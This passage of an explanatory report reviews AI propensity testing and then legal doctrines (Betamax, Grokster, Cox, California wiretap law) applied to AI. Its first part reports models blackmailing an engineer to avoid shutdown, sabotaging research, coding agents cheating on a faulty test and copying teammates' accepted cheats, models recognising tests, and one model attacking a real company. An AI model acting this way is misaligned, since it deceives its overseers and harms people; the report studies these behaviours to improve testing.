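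Järviniemi and colleagues measure these changes in odds, the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A rise in the rate of misbehaviour from 1% to 5% and a rise from 50% to 54% are both increases of four percentage points, but the first multiplies the odds by more than five (from 1:99 to 5:95) and the second by only about 1.2 (from 1:1 to 54:46). Using odds also lets the researchers combine results from models and environments with very different starting rates. Their statistical model gives each pair of model and environment its own baseline, then estimates how much each feature multiplies the odds.

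Four features had the largest effects: giving the model a goal, creating a conflict between its goals and people's, telling it not to act in ways people would disapprove of, and telling it whether to act independently. Together, the strategic features explained about as much of the behaviour as the others did. More capable models didn't respond more to the strategic features overall, but they seemed more sensitive to conflicts between goals.

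Whether the unsanctioned action would achieve its purpose made little difference. The paper treats this as some evidence that the models weren't choosing actions mainly for their consequences, but adds that the cues about whether the action would work were often subtle, so the models may have missed them.

Some apparent misbehaviour also looked less serious on closer inspection. In one environment, a user asks an assistant to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models practically never failed to send it unless their goals conflicted with people's. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that the models had often asked the user for clarification before going ahead. This counted as unsanctioned behaviour, but a careful human assistant might have done the same.

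A legislator couldn't use these results to set a maximum rate of misbehaviour. If the odds are one in a million, doubling them only raises them to one in 500,000. The results are more useful for deciding what to require of companies that deploy models. For example, instructions against misbehaviour had a large effect, so a rule could require companies to include them.

### Tuning a test until something goes wrong

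Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no unsanctioned behaviour in the first versions of their environments, and then changed the environments until some appeared. They believe this practice is common in misalignment research. It is reasonable if the aim is only to show that a model can misbehave, but it can badly mislead researchers who want to know why the model misbehaves.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of runs, whether or not it is threatened with replacement. A researcher writes 40 versions of a scenario containing such a threat and runs each one 20 times. There is about a 96% chance that at least one version will produce three or more cases of misbehaviour, a rate of at least 15%. The researcher keeps the version with the highest rate, removes the threat, and runs it again. The rate falls to around 5%. The threat appears to have tripled the rate, but the first rate was high only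 because the researcher selected the highest of 40 results that varied by chance.

Running the chosen version again with the threat still in it would expose this mistake, because the rate would fall to around 5% there too. It is harder to correct for the researcher having kept whichever changes produced misbehaviour in combination with one particular threat. Those changes might work less well without that threat for many reasons, such as the story no longer making sense, and the drop would then not be evidence of self-preservation.

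Both problems are examples of circular analysis, in which researchers select data using the effect they are looking for and then treat that data as evidence of the effect. To reduce the risk, Järviniemi and colleagues tested each change on random combinations of the 12 features, so that they wouldn't favour scenarios with threats over scenarios without them. They also chose the models for each test at random and registered their research questions in advance.

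These precautions make the comparisons between features more trustworthy, but the environments are still not typical. The paper notes that all 11 were tuned to bring out bad behaviour, and that it is unclear how well the results apply to more natural settings.

### When training improves only the test

Developers also use propensity tests to check whether training has worked. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic on older Claude models, which had sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model could avoid a shutdown by blackmailing an engineer. In two others, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Averaged over these three tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases.

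The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of similar dilemmas in which an assistant resisted the temptation, but this reduced the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and nearly tripling this data lowered it to about 1%.

Training of this sort did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which put the model in other kinds of situations, so those scores alone would wrongly suggest that Anthropic had nearly solved the problem. Kutasov and colleagues call the approach risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. They report a similar pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released after training it on such dilemmas. It hardly ever resorted to blackmail in the test, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude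 Opus 4.5, which hadn't been trained on them.

Training on examples in which the assistant gives thoughtful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma generalized better. The assistant faces no dilemma itself and takes no action, so these examples are quite unlike the test. Yet they improved the test score as much as the larger set of imitation dilemmas did, with about 1/28 of the data. The model also did better on an older version of the company's general audit.

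A low score on a propensity test is stronger evidence when the model's training didn't resemble the test. A regulator who relied on such a test would want to know what the developer had trained the model on, and would have good reason to keep some tests secret.

### The same model in a team

A test can also miss the circumstances that matter most. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied AI agents that write software, alone and in teams. Each agent received a programming problem with several tests for checking the code, but one test was wrong, so a correct program would always fail it. An agent could cheat by writing code that produced the answer the faulty test expected. The instructions forbade this and told agents that couldn't finish the task to stop and explain why. The study counted stopping as honest behaviour and, unlike PropensityBench,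 didn't put more pressure on agents that stopped.

When agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% of them cheated. In teams, they could read a shared record of their teammates' code submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected. Among agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work. The model and the rule against cheating were the same throughout.

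Even agents working alone can face different circumstances. When Vaid added a sentence telling lone agents that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, 30 out of 68 cheated.

One explanation is that agents took the acceptance as permission. Another is that the teammate's code showed them how to cheat, in which case the record would have partly increased what they could do. The experiments support both. Agents copied the same cheat much less often when the record described it as rejected, so the label mattered. But most still copied it, and lone agents also cheated more after seeing the code with no name or label attached (12 out of 60, compared with 4 out of 60).

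Every OpenAI model that Vaid tested showed a tendency to copy a teammate's cheat once it had been accepted, but Claude Opus 5.5 did not. In all 84 cases where Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. So not all AI agents working in teams have this tendency.

Vaid also put agents in networks of 256, where each could see the work of six neighbours and one agent always cheated. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But when these agents moved on to a second problem, none of them cheated.

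All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results don't show how often cheating would start or spread in real companies. But they do show that a developer could correctly measure a rate of 7% and still be badly wrong about what the same model would do in a team. Vaid recommends that developers also test agents in settings where they can see each other's graded work.

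### Models that recognise a test

Even if a test avoids all these problems and reproduces real use in detail, the model may still notice that it is a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts of AI systems at work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 AUROC, well above chance but far from perfect. Within each family of commercial models, the newest did best.

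This measures an ability, and a model that can spot a test when asked won't necessarily consider whether it is being tested otherwise. If it does, Li and colleagues point out that it might behave well because it believes someone is checking, or badly because it believes nothing in a simulation has real consequences. The second possibility recalls the Mythos 5 incidents, in which the model repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation while attacking a real company.

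Several studies from 2026 found that models behave differently, usually more safely, when they recognise a test. The evidence is mixed on how much the recognition itself causes the difference. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes work by Aranguri and Bloom, who found that models which mentioned being tested tended to behave more safely, and that recognising a test made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more often. However, Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that recognising a test had little effect on how open-weight models performed on benchmarks.

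Developers can look for signs of the problem. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the Beam model mentioned being tested during safety tests with how often it did so when responding to real users. The rates were similar except in a test of jailbreaks. That is mildly reassuring, but the report warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites related evidence that training models on documents about how such tests work raised their scores on safety benchmarks, although the models never mentioned a test.

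More realistic tests would help, but only up to a point. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that many of the risks AISI tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that companies probably don't yet give to models. A model that knows this could reasonably suspect it is being tested, however convincing the details are.

The most direct check would be to compare test results with what models do in real use. Companies already collect a lot of data on real use, but *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) argues that they mostly measure things like clicks, customer retention and completed tasks, which can't confirm a claim about alignment based on a benchmark. Better records could confirm such claims for everyday work like answering emails or writing code, but not for high-stakes tasks until companies start trusting models with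 them.

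## The Betamax rule: a lawful use protects the maker

Testers may treat a model as dangerous because it can do a single harmful thing. American copyright law has an older test of what a product can do, which instead protects the seller if the product has one substantial lawful use. The Supreme Court adopted this rule in 1984 in a case about Sony's Betamax video recorder, and it applies even if the seller knows that some buyers will use the product unlawfully.

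The rule limits secondary liability, which is liability for someone else's infringement. Someone who copies a film without permission infringes the copyright directly and may owe its owner damages. But when thousands of people are copying, owners often prefer to sue the company whose product or service made it possible. The Copyright Act does not spell out when one person is liable for another's infringement, so judges have developed two doctrines. *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), a Congressional Research Service report for American legislators, explains both. Vicarious liability applies to those who profit directly from infringement that they have the right and ability to stop, such as the owner of a venue where a band plays songs without permission. They can be liable even if they don't know about the infringement. Contributory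 liability, the kind that the Betamax rule restricts, applies to those who intentionally encourage or assist infringement.

### Recording a programme to watch later

Universal City Studios and Walt Disney Productions sued Sony in 1976 over the Betamax, which could record one television channel while its owner watched another and had a timer for recording when nobody was at home. The studios asked for damages and for an order to stop Sony making and selling the machine. They asked for nothing from the people who had recorded their programmes.

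Sony and the studios both surveyed several hundred Betamax owners, and the U.S. Supreme Court reported the results in *Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984). Most owners mainly used the machine for "time-shifting", which meant recording a programme, watching it once later and then erasing it. In the studios' survey, 75.4% of owners did this at least half the time. Many also kept libraries of tapes.

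The Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four. It found time-shifting lawful, partly because many copyright owners were happy to allow it. Officials from the baseball, football, basketball and hockey leagues testified that they had no objection, as did Fred Rogers, who made a popular children's programme. The Court also found that time-shifting the studios' own programmes was "fair use", which is copying that the law allows without the owner's permission. The studios had not shown that time-shifting was likely to harm them.

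Some owners might still use their machines unlawfully, for example to copy films and sell them. To decide whether Sony was liable for that, the Court borrowed a rule from patent law. A company is liable if it sells a component that it knows is specially made for infringing a patent, but not if the component is a "staple article", an ordinary product with substantial lawful uses. Someone who sells dry ice isn't liable merely because a customer puts it in a patented refrigeration system without permission. Otherwise the patent's owner could control the trade in dry ice. The majority thought the studios were seeking a similar power over video recorders, and held that selling copying equipment is not contributory infringement if the equipment is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses".

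The majority's test was whether the machine was capable of substantial lawful use. They didn't define how much use is substantial, because time-shifting was plainly enough. Justice Blackmun, writing for the four dissenters, would have considered what people actually did with the machine. Sony would not be liable if a significant portion of the use was lawful, but could be if virtually all of it was infringing. The trial court had not measured the proportion, so Blackmun wanted to send the case back.

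### What Grokster added

In the early 2000s, the companies Grokster and StreamCast gave away software that let people copy files directly from each other's computers. People downloaded more than 100 million copies of it. A statistician working for the film and music companies found that nearly 90% of the files on one of the file-sharing networks were copyrighted. Grokster and StreamCast knew that their users mostly infringed copyright, but they couldn't see who was copying what. A federal appeals court held that the Betamax rule protected them because the software had substantial lawful uses and they didn't know of specific infringements that they could have acted on.

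The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd.* (2005). It held that anyone who distributes a product "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for the infringement that results, whatever else the product can do. Lawyers call this inducement. Both companies had courted former users of Napster, an earlier service notorious for illegal copying, and neither had tried to develop a filter. They sold advertising, so they earned more when people used the software more, and most of that use was infringing. The Court sent the case back so that the inducement claim could go ahead.

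*Grokster* also explains why a product's capabilities mattered. If a product is "good for nothing else" but infringement, a court can fairly presume that the seller intended infringement. Someone who sells video recorders may have an innocent purpose, so the copyright owner needs evidence of intent other than the sale, such as advertisements. It isn't enough that the seller knows some customers infringe or gives them ordinary technical support.

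The justices disagreed about whether Grokster's software would have passed the Betamax test, and the Court left the question open. Justice Breyer, joined by two other justices, thought it would. He reasoned that about 10% of the files appeared to be lawful, close to the roughly 9% of Betamax recordings that copyright owners had clearly authorised, and that lawful sharing was likely to grow. Justice Ginsburg, also joined by two others, thought the evidence of lawful use was mostly anecdotal and that infringing use might far exceed lawful use.

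In his opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court case, Breyer also read "capable" more narrowly than AI testers do. He took it to mean that lawful uses are plausible, not just theoretically possible. The rule would therefore not protect descramblers, devices that unscramble television signals, even though someone could theoretically use one lawfully. A tester counts anything that a serious attempt can get out of a system, while a judge applying Breyer's reading would also have to predict what buyers are likely to do with the product.

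### A billion dollars for shared music

Cox Communications provides internet access to about six million subscribers. Sony Music and other music companies hired a firm to detect illegal sharing of their songs and trace it to particular internet connections. Over about two years, the firm sent Cox 163,148 notices of infringement. Cox responded with warnings and suspensions, and a subscriber who drew 13 notices risked losing service altogether. But Cox cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement, while it cut off hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox said its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement that the notices identified.

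A jury found Cox liable for vicarious and contributory infringement and awarded $1 billion for 10,017 works, almost $100,000 each. An appeals court rejected the vicarious claim because Cox charged a flat monthly fee and so did not profit directly from infringement, and it ordered a new assessment of damages. It upheld the contributory claim, finding that Cox had supplied a service knowing that the recipients would use it to infringe.

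The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* on 25 March 2026, with all nine justices voting to reverse. Justice Thomas wrote for seven of them that a provider is liable for contributing to infringement only if it intended people to use its service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement or that the service is "tailored to" infringement, meaning that it has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Neither condition applied, because Cox had discouraged infringement and people use its internet service for many lawful purposes.

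Thomas gave two reasons why knowledge was not enough. The Court had already said so several times, beginning with a 1911 case about an unauthorised film of *Ben-Hur*. And because Congress had never written secondary liability into the Copyright Act, the justices were reluctant to extend it beyond their earlier decisions. Patently-O's *Knowledge Isn't Enough* (2026) points out that the two remaining forms of liability match those in the patent statute.

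Lower courts had applied a broader standard. The law professor Tyler Ochoa writes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that appeals courts had for more than 50 years found companies liable if they knew of infringement and materially contributed to it, and that the majority seemingly rejected this. Before the ruling, Boyden (2025) had urged the Court to adopt a similar test, under which a company would be liable if it knew of infringement and substantially assisted it. Judges use the same test for people who help someone commit other civil wrongs.

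Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to limiting liability to these two forms. She would also have considered whether Cox had aided and abetted the infringement. She said judges can sometimes infer intent from knowledge. If you give someone a gun knowing for certain that they will shoot somebody, a court may treat you as having intended to help, even if you didn't want anyone to be shot. But Cox knew only which connection someone had used. It didn't know whether that person was the subscriber, a relative, or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password, and some connections served thousands of people. Sotomayor concluded that Cox had been at most indifferent, which was not enough to make it liable.

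She also wrote that, under the majority's rule, a provider could sell an internet connection without any risk of liability to a customer who says another company cut him off after years of piracy. She thought the rule made part of a 1998 statute pointless. The statute protects internet providers from secondary liability if they have a reasonable policy of cutting off repeat infringers, but a provider that isn't liable anyway doesn't need the protection. Thomas answered that the statute creates defences and does not itself make anyone liable.

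### Should one lawful use be enough?

One argument for the Betamax rule is that general tools have both lawful and unlawful uses. People can infringe copyright with a typewriter, a camera or a photocopier, and a shop can't sell a camera that works only for lawful uses. But a product with some lawful use can still do more harm than good. Nearly all of its use might be unlawful, as seems to have been true of Grokster's software.

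Breyer answered that the proportion can change. Home video rental grew into an industry after the Betamax case, though the decision hadn't mentioned it, and a court that judged the machine by how people used it in 1978 would have missed this. That is a good reason to be cautious about banning new products because of their early users, but it doesn't account for how severe the harm is. An illegal copy of a song costs its owner some money, while a single misuse of a tool for designing viruses could kill many people. A rule that tolerates some illegal copying may be unsuitable for such a tool.

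Another argument is that makers can't police their buyers. Sony had no contact with Betamax owners after the sale and couldn't have known what each of them recorded. But a maker can control its product's design. Blackmun suggested that Sony might build a recorder that let broadcasters block the copying of particular programmes. Breyer answered arguments like this by saying that judges are poorly placed to decide what is technically feasible. In *Grokster*, companies that sold filters said filtering was easy, while several computer scientists with no apparent stake in the case said it wasn't.

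The objection is stronger when a company runs a service. The Betamax majority distinguished Sony from defendants who had an ongoing relationship with the infringer and could control what the infringer did. A company that hosts an AI model has such a relationship with its users, because it receives every request, produces every answer on computers it controls, and can close an account at any time. Anthropic has disrupted espionage and extortion operations that used its models, so such a company can sometimes detect and stop misuse. The maker of an open-weight model is more like Sony, because its contact with users may end when they download the model.

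After *Cox*, this objection has little legal force. Cox also had a continuing relationship with its subscribers and could disconnect them, yet the Court held that knowing about infringement and failing to stop it did not make the company liable. Internet providers can't directly control what people do online and often can't tell who is doing it. Those facts could distinguish Cox from an AI company, but Thomas's rule does not depend on them. They matter much more under Sotomayor's approach, because an AI company might know exactly which user is infringing and what that user plans to do next.

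The relationship could still matter for vicarious liability, which *Cox* did not change. The company hosting a model can supervise its users, so the dispute would probably be about whether it profits directly from infringement. A flat subscription resembles Cox's monthly fee. A company that charges per word its model produces earns a little more every time someone uses the model to infringe, although a court might not consider that profit direct enough.

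Finally, supporters argue that liability would deprive lawful users of useful products. A court can order payment without banning a product, and in the Betamax case the appeals court suggested that Sony might pay the studios a continuing royalty, which would have made recorders more expensive but left them on sale. But American copyright law allows damages of $750 to $30,000 for each work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement is wilful. If users of a new product copied a million works, even the minimum would come to $750 million. Breyer feared that inventors would abandon useful products because they couldn't predict how a court would rule.

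This concern has to be weighed against the risk that companies will skip precautions if they face no liability. Sotomayor pointed out that Cox is now free to abandon its system of warnings. A rule that required reasonable precautions, and protected any company that took them, would put less pressure on lawful products than open-ended damages would. But someone would have to decide which precautions are reasonable, the task Breyer wanted to spare judges.

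### Applying the test to three AI models

The Betamax rule applies to copyright, but legislators or judges could use the same test for other harms. A general-purpose model that can draft letters, write software and summarise reports, and can also help people break into computer networks, would pass easily, because any one of its ordinary uses would count as a substantial lawful use. Releasing the model would not by itself make the developer liable for a user's break-in, even if the developer's own tests had shown that the model was very good at hacking.

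Almost every general-purpose system would pass this test for the same reason. New abilities tend to bring new lawful uses, and those uses protect the developer however many harmful abilities the system also has. A more powerful model could therefore leave its developer safer under this test, while raising more concern in a dangerous-capability evaluation.

Tendencies make no difference under the rule either. A video recorder has none, since it records whatever its owner chooses. An AI model that refuses 98% of harmful requests and one that refuses none would both have substantial lawful uses. A developer's work on refusals could matter as evidence of its intent, just as Cox's warnings counted in its favour and the missing filters counted against Grokster. But the lack of a filter can't establish liability by itself.

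A model tuned only to make illegal images, such as images of child sexual abuse, is the closest match to Breyer's descrambler. Its maker might argue that it could still draw a landscape, perhaps after further training. That would show a capability in the sense that testers use, but it wouldn't help the maker if nobody plausibly wants the model for landscapes. The maker might also point to the many lawful uses of image generators in general. Ginsburg criticised the lower courts in *Grokster* for similarly confusing the companies' own software with file-sharing technology as a whole.

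The result would change if the tuned model also made good illustrations and many people used it for lawful work. Under the definition in *Cox*, a service with a substantial lawful use isn't tailored to infringement, so a victim would have to prove inducement. In ordinary English, we might still call the model "tailored" to illegal images because its maker had trained it to produce them. Criminal law may still prohibit making or distributing such a model on other grounds.

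Suppose a company advertises the general-purpose model as the easiest way to break into a former employer's network. The model still passes the Betamax test, but the advertisement is strong evidence of inducement. If a customer then used the model for a break-in, the company could be liable, while a competitor that sold an identical model for office work would not be. Because the difference lies entirely in the company's conduct, the rule is fairly easy to avoid. A company that privately expects criminal customers can keep that out of its advertising and internal messages.

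### Copying by the developer itself

The staple-article rule doesn't protect a developer from liability for its own infringement. If a company copies books without permission to train a model, its customers' lawful uses of the model don't excuse the copying. In the Betamax case, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that what third parties do "would be wholly irrelevant" to a claim of direct infringement. The company may have other defences, including fair use.

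It can be harder to tell who infringed when a model's answer contains protected text. If a user asks for the full lyrics of a song and gets them, the user looks like the owner of a Betamax and the developer looks like Sony. If the user asks for an original birthday poem and gets someone else's lyrics, it is much harder to say that the user did the copying. A court might then treat the developer as the direct infringer. The model's tendency to reproduce protected text would then matter a great deal, because it would affect how often the developer infringed.

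*Cox* will make it harder to hold companies liable for their users' infringement. The Congressional Research Service expects the decision to affect cases in which people use generative AI to produce infringing material, and notes that Congress could write its own standard for secondary liability. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026) predicts "profound implications" for companies that make generative AI.

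Judges in AI cases had to deal with the decision almost immediately. Within hours, Vince Chhabria, a federal judge in California, let a group of authors add a contributory claim to their lawsuit against Meta, MLex reported. They allege that Meta uploaded pirated books to other people while downloading them through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system. The claim concerns how Meta obtained the books, not what users later did with its models. Chhabria did not decide whether the claim was correct.

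The next day, the court hearing Abdi Nazemian and others' case against the chip company NVIDIA ordered both sides to file further arguments on NVIDIA's request to dismiss it, according to Banner Witcoff's *The Supreme Court Clarifies Intent is the Touchstone for Contributory Copyright Liability*. The law firm counted dozens of pending copyright cases against AI companies and expected *Cox* to come up often. Developers in those cases can use the Betamax rule to answer claims about what customers did, but they will need a different defence for anything they copied themselves.

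## Wiretap and autodialer law: when ability counts as use

The Betamax rule protects a product's seller because the product has lawful uses, but under California's wiretap law, what a company is able to do can count against it. Several judges have held that a company that records conversations for its customers is an outside listener if it is able to use the recordings for itself, whether or not it does.

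The California Invasion of Privacy Act dates from 1967, when legislators were mainly thinking of telephones. Section 631(a), which Public.Law's *Penal Code section 631* reproduces, forbids tapping a telephone line. It also forbids reading a message, or trying to learn its contents, "while the same is in transit" without the consent of all parties. Two further clauses forbid using information from such an interception and helping someone else carry one out. Offenders can go to jail, and victims can sue. According to Privacy World, a law-firm blog, victims can claim at least $5,000 per violation without proving a loss. At that rate, a company that secretly recorded a million calls could in theory owe $5 billion.

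### The tape recorder and the friend on the line

People can't eavesdrop on their own conversations, so the ban on reading messages in transit doesn't apply to the parties. Judges usually explain this exemption with two California cases. In *Rogers v. Ulrich* (1975), Ulrich taped a telephone call with Rogers and later played the tape to someone else. The court found no violation, because people always know that the person they are talking to can hear them. In *Ribas v. Clark* (1985), a woman asked a friend to listen on another handset while she talked to her former husband. The California Supreme Court held that this was eavesdropping, even though one of the speakers had arranged it. People who confide in someone accept that their words may be repeated, but an unannounced listener takes away their control over who hears those words firsthand.

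Businesses now hire software companies to record their website visitors, transcribe their calls and answer the phone. Lawsuits over this often depend on whether the vendor is a third party, like the friend, or is more like Ulrich's tape recorder, in which case nobody has eavesdropped. A third-party vendor may be liable for reading messages in transit, and the business may be liable for helping.

### Whether the vendor used the data or could have

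Judges have developed two main tests for whether a vendor counts as a third party. *Graham v. Noom* (2021) is the leading case for the extension test, under which a vendor is a third party only if it uses the data for its own purposes. Noom's website ran software from a vendor called FullStory that recorded visitors' keystrokes, clicks and scrolling so that Noom could replay them. FullStory kept the recordings on its servers, but the plaintiffs didn't allege that it had used them itself. The judge decided that FullStory was an extension of Noom and had supplied the equivalent of a tape recorder. The result would have been different for a data broker that collected information from other companies' websites and sold it.

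The capability test comes from *Javier v. Assurance IQ, LLC*, a January 2023 decision by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Florentino Javier had entered health information on a website that offered life insurance quotes. A vendor called ActiveProspect recorded his keystrokes and clicks with TrustedForm, a product that helps companies prove that customers agreed to be contacted. Javier didn't allege that ActiveProspect had used his information for its own purposes, but Judge Charles Breyer held that it was enough that the company could do so.

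Breyer gave two reasons. First, Section 631(a) has a separate clause that penalises use, and that clause would be largely redundant if plaintiffs also had to prove use under the clause on reading messages. Second, in the case of the friend on the line, the California Supreme Court hadn't considered what the friend meant to do with the information. The harm was that a second person was listening. Breyer still dismissed Javier's complaint because he had sued too late, but allowed him to amend it.

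A defender of the extension test could answer the point about wording by treating use as evidence of whom the vendor was working for rather than as part of the offence. Breyer's other reason may support a broader rule than the capability test. If the harm is the presence of a second listener, it shouldn't matter whether the listener can do anything with what it hears. Some judges do treat any separate company as a third party. The capability test is a compromise between that view and *Graham*, since it exempts a vendor that can use the data only to serve its customer.

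### Google's software in other companies' call centres

In *Ambriz v. Google*, people who had called Verizon, Hulu, GoDaddy and Home Depot sued Google over an AI product those companies used for customer service. The product includes a virtual agent that can talk to callers. When a human agent takes over, the software gives them a live transcript and suggested replies. The plaintiffs alleged that Google listened to and transcribed their calls without their knowledge or consent.

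Google asked the court to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides only whether they plausibly describe a violation. Google mainly argued that it had merely supplied its customers with a tool, like a tape recorder. The law firm Goodwin reports that Google also denied training its AI on the calls, which it could do only with its customers' permission.

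In February 2025 the judge refused to dismiss the case. ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025) explains that the judge chose the capability test because section 631(a) already has a clause about use. Google's terms of service stated that it could use data from the calls if the business agreed. FBT Gibbons' *CIPA Litigation and the “Technological Capability” to Violate California’s Privacy Laws* quotes the judge's conclusion that Google plausibly had the "technological capability" to use data from the calls, and that it didn't matter whether Google had ever done so. The plaintiffs had alleged that Google could use the calls to improve its AI models, which would be a purpose of Google's own.

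The judge rejected three other defences. Google argued that its software wasn't a "person", but the judge held that Google was one and had acted through its software. The judge also found that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Google learned the contents of calls in transit, because the software analysed the calls as they happened. Finally, the judge held that mobile phones count as telephones. The ruling let the case proceed to the exchange of evidence, but it didn't find Google liable, and Google could still dispute the facts.

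Six months later, another judge of the same court applied the capability test in *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies, Inc.* (2025). Eliza Taylor had called a Domino's in California to order a delivery. An automated assistant thanked her for calling Domino's and took her name, address and card details. ConverseNow, which handles millions of restaurant calls each month, ran the assistant. The company argued that it was an extension of Domino's. But its website described a "self-learning system" that improved by processing those calls, and its privacy policy allowed it to use the information to improve its products and advertisements.

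Taylor alleged actual use as well as ability, so her claim might well have survived under the extension test too. The same is true of *Valencia v. Invoca*, in which a judge in southern California adopted the capability test in November 2025. The choice of test matters less when AI vendors advertise that they learn from their customers' conversations, as they often do. It matters most for vendors that could learn from the conversations but say they don't.

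### Contractual and technical limits

Google argued that its contracts prohibited it from using calls without permission. According to National Law Review's *Extension Vs. Capability* (2025), the judge replied that a prohibition doesn't change what Google is able to do. A contract makes misuse less likely, so in the language of AI testing it affects a company's propensity but not its capability. A caller also has little reason to rely on the contract, because Google and Verizon can change it whenever they like without the caller's consent. Still, the result is harsh for a vendor that keeps its word, because on this issue the court treats it no better than one that made no promise.

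A vendor that makes use technically impossible is in a much stronger position. A transcription company that erases the audio immediately and encrypts each transcript with a key only its customer holds would count as a tape recorder under the reasoning in *Javier*. Plaintiffs also have to allege facts that make the ability plausible. In a case about chat software Salesforce supplied to Kaiser, a healthcare company, the judge adopted the capability test but found the first complaint inadequate because it didn't show that Salesforce could do anything with the messages except pass them to Kaiser. After the plaintiffs added details about how Salesforce used messages to train its AI models, the judge accepted that Salesforce was a third party.

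True impossibility is hard to achieve. In a second lawsuit about TrustedForm, over an insurance form on Prudential's website, ActiveProspect argued that it couldn't find a particular visitor's recording without a web address that the website's owner held, and that it couldn't retrieve recordings in bulk. Breyer (2025), in *Torres v. Prudential Financial, Inc.*, rejected this argument because some employees had "superuser" access, which let them log into customers' accounts and watch the recordings. As far as the evidence showed, they did so only to fix problems, but the capability test doesn't depend on what they did. A vendor that wanted to rely on impossibility would have to give up this kind of customer support or find a way to provide it without seeing the data.

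### Is ability a fair test?

Callers can't see what happens to a recording after they hang up. If they had to allege actual use before a court would let them demand evidence, the vendors that hid their use best would be the hardest to sue. The capability test avoids this problem because outsiders can often show from a company's public documents that it could use the recordings. The test also suits a law about secret listening, since the caller has lost some privacy by the time the vendor decides what to do with the data.

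The usual objection to a capability test is that almost any cloud service can use the data it stores, since a company can normally read files on its own computers unless it has taken unusual steps to prevent this. Because nearly all vendors fail the test, it does little to separate those that exploit conversations from those that only store them. It also gives vendors less reason to promise restraint and more reason to keep their privacy policies vague, because plaintiffs use candid ones as evidence.

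The test can also favour large companies without protecting the people being recorded. ActiveProspect pointed out that Javier would have had no claim if Assurance had written the recording software itself. Breyer agreed, but answered that it has always mattered who holds the tape recorder. Yet a website's visitors may be no better off when a large insurer records them with its own software than when a small one hires a vendor that never looks at the recordings.

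Companies can avoid liability by getting consent. In *Javier*, the defendants complained that disclosing every vendor would be impractical, and Breyer replied that websites ask for consent all the time. But the notice may have to be specific. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes a lawsuit by a woman who called a Chipotle restaurant and reached an AI agent from the company SoundHound. She heard a notice that the call would be recorded, but argues that it didn't disclose that another company would receive her words and use them to improve its AI.

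### What ability does not prove

The capability test determines only whether the vendor is a third party. Plaintiffs who rely on the clause about reading messages must also prove conduct, by showing that the vendor read the messages, or tried to, while they were in transit. Several plaintiffs have failed to prove this. In *Torres*, Breyer found that ActiveProspect was able to use the data but gave judgment for the defendants because the plaintiffs lacked evidence that it had read the messages in transit.

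The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, reached a similar result in July 2025. In *Gutierrez v. Converse*, a customer sued the shoe company over its website's chat feature, which ran on Salesforce's software. The court ruled for Converse because she had no evidence that Salesforce had read her messages in transit. One judge would also have held that the clause on tapping telephone lines doesn't cover the internet. The court did not choose between the extension and capability tests, and its decision was unpublished, so it doesn't bind other courts.

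In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit decided *Popa v. Microsoft*, a suit under Pennsylvania's wiretap law over software that recorded how people used a website. The court held that the plaintiff lacked the concrete injury required for standing in federal court, because she hadn't identified any embarrassing, invasive or otherwise private information that the software had collected. It compared the software to a shop assistant watching customers. Aiello argues in *The Collapse of Capability Theory* that the decision could end capability-based claims in federal court, but acknowledges that the judges didn't reject the capability test. They didn't interpret California's statute.

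The evidence since then is mixed. *Valencia* came after *Popa* and still adopted the capability test. In January 2026 a federal judge in Illinois held that secretly listening to a phone call was enough for standing, because it closely resembled a traditional invasion of privacy. *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026) reports that the judge nevertheless dismissed the claim. The claim relied only on the federal Wiretap Act, which exempts communications providers that intercept calls in the ordinary course of business.

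*Thele v. Google* shows most clearly that alleging a system's ability may not be enough. The plaintiffs alleged that Google had switched on its Gemini AI by default in Gmail, Chat and Meet, where it could read private messages. In July 2026 the judge dismissed their complaint for lack of standing because, as Bleicher and Landis explain, they had alleged what Gemini could access but hadn't identified any personal information that it did access. They have since amended the complaint. State courts can be less strict about standing, which is probably why the woman who called Chipotle sued in state court and made no federal claims.

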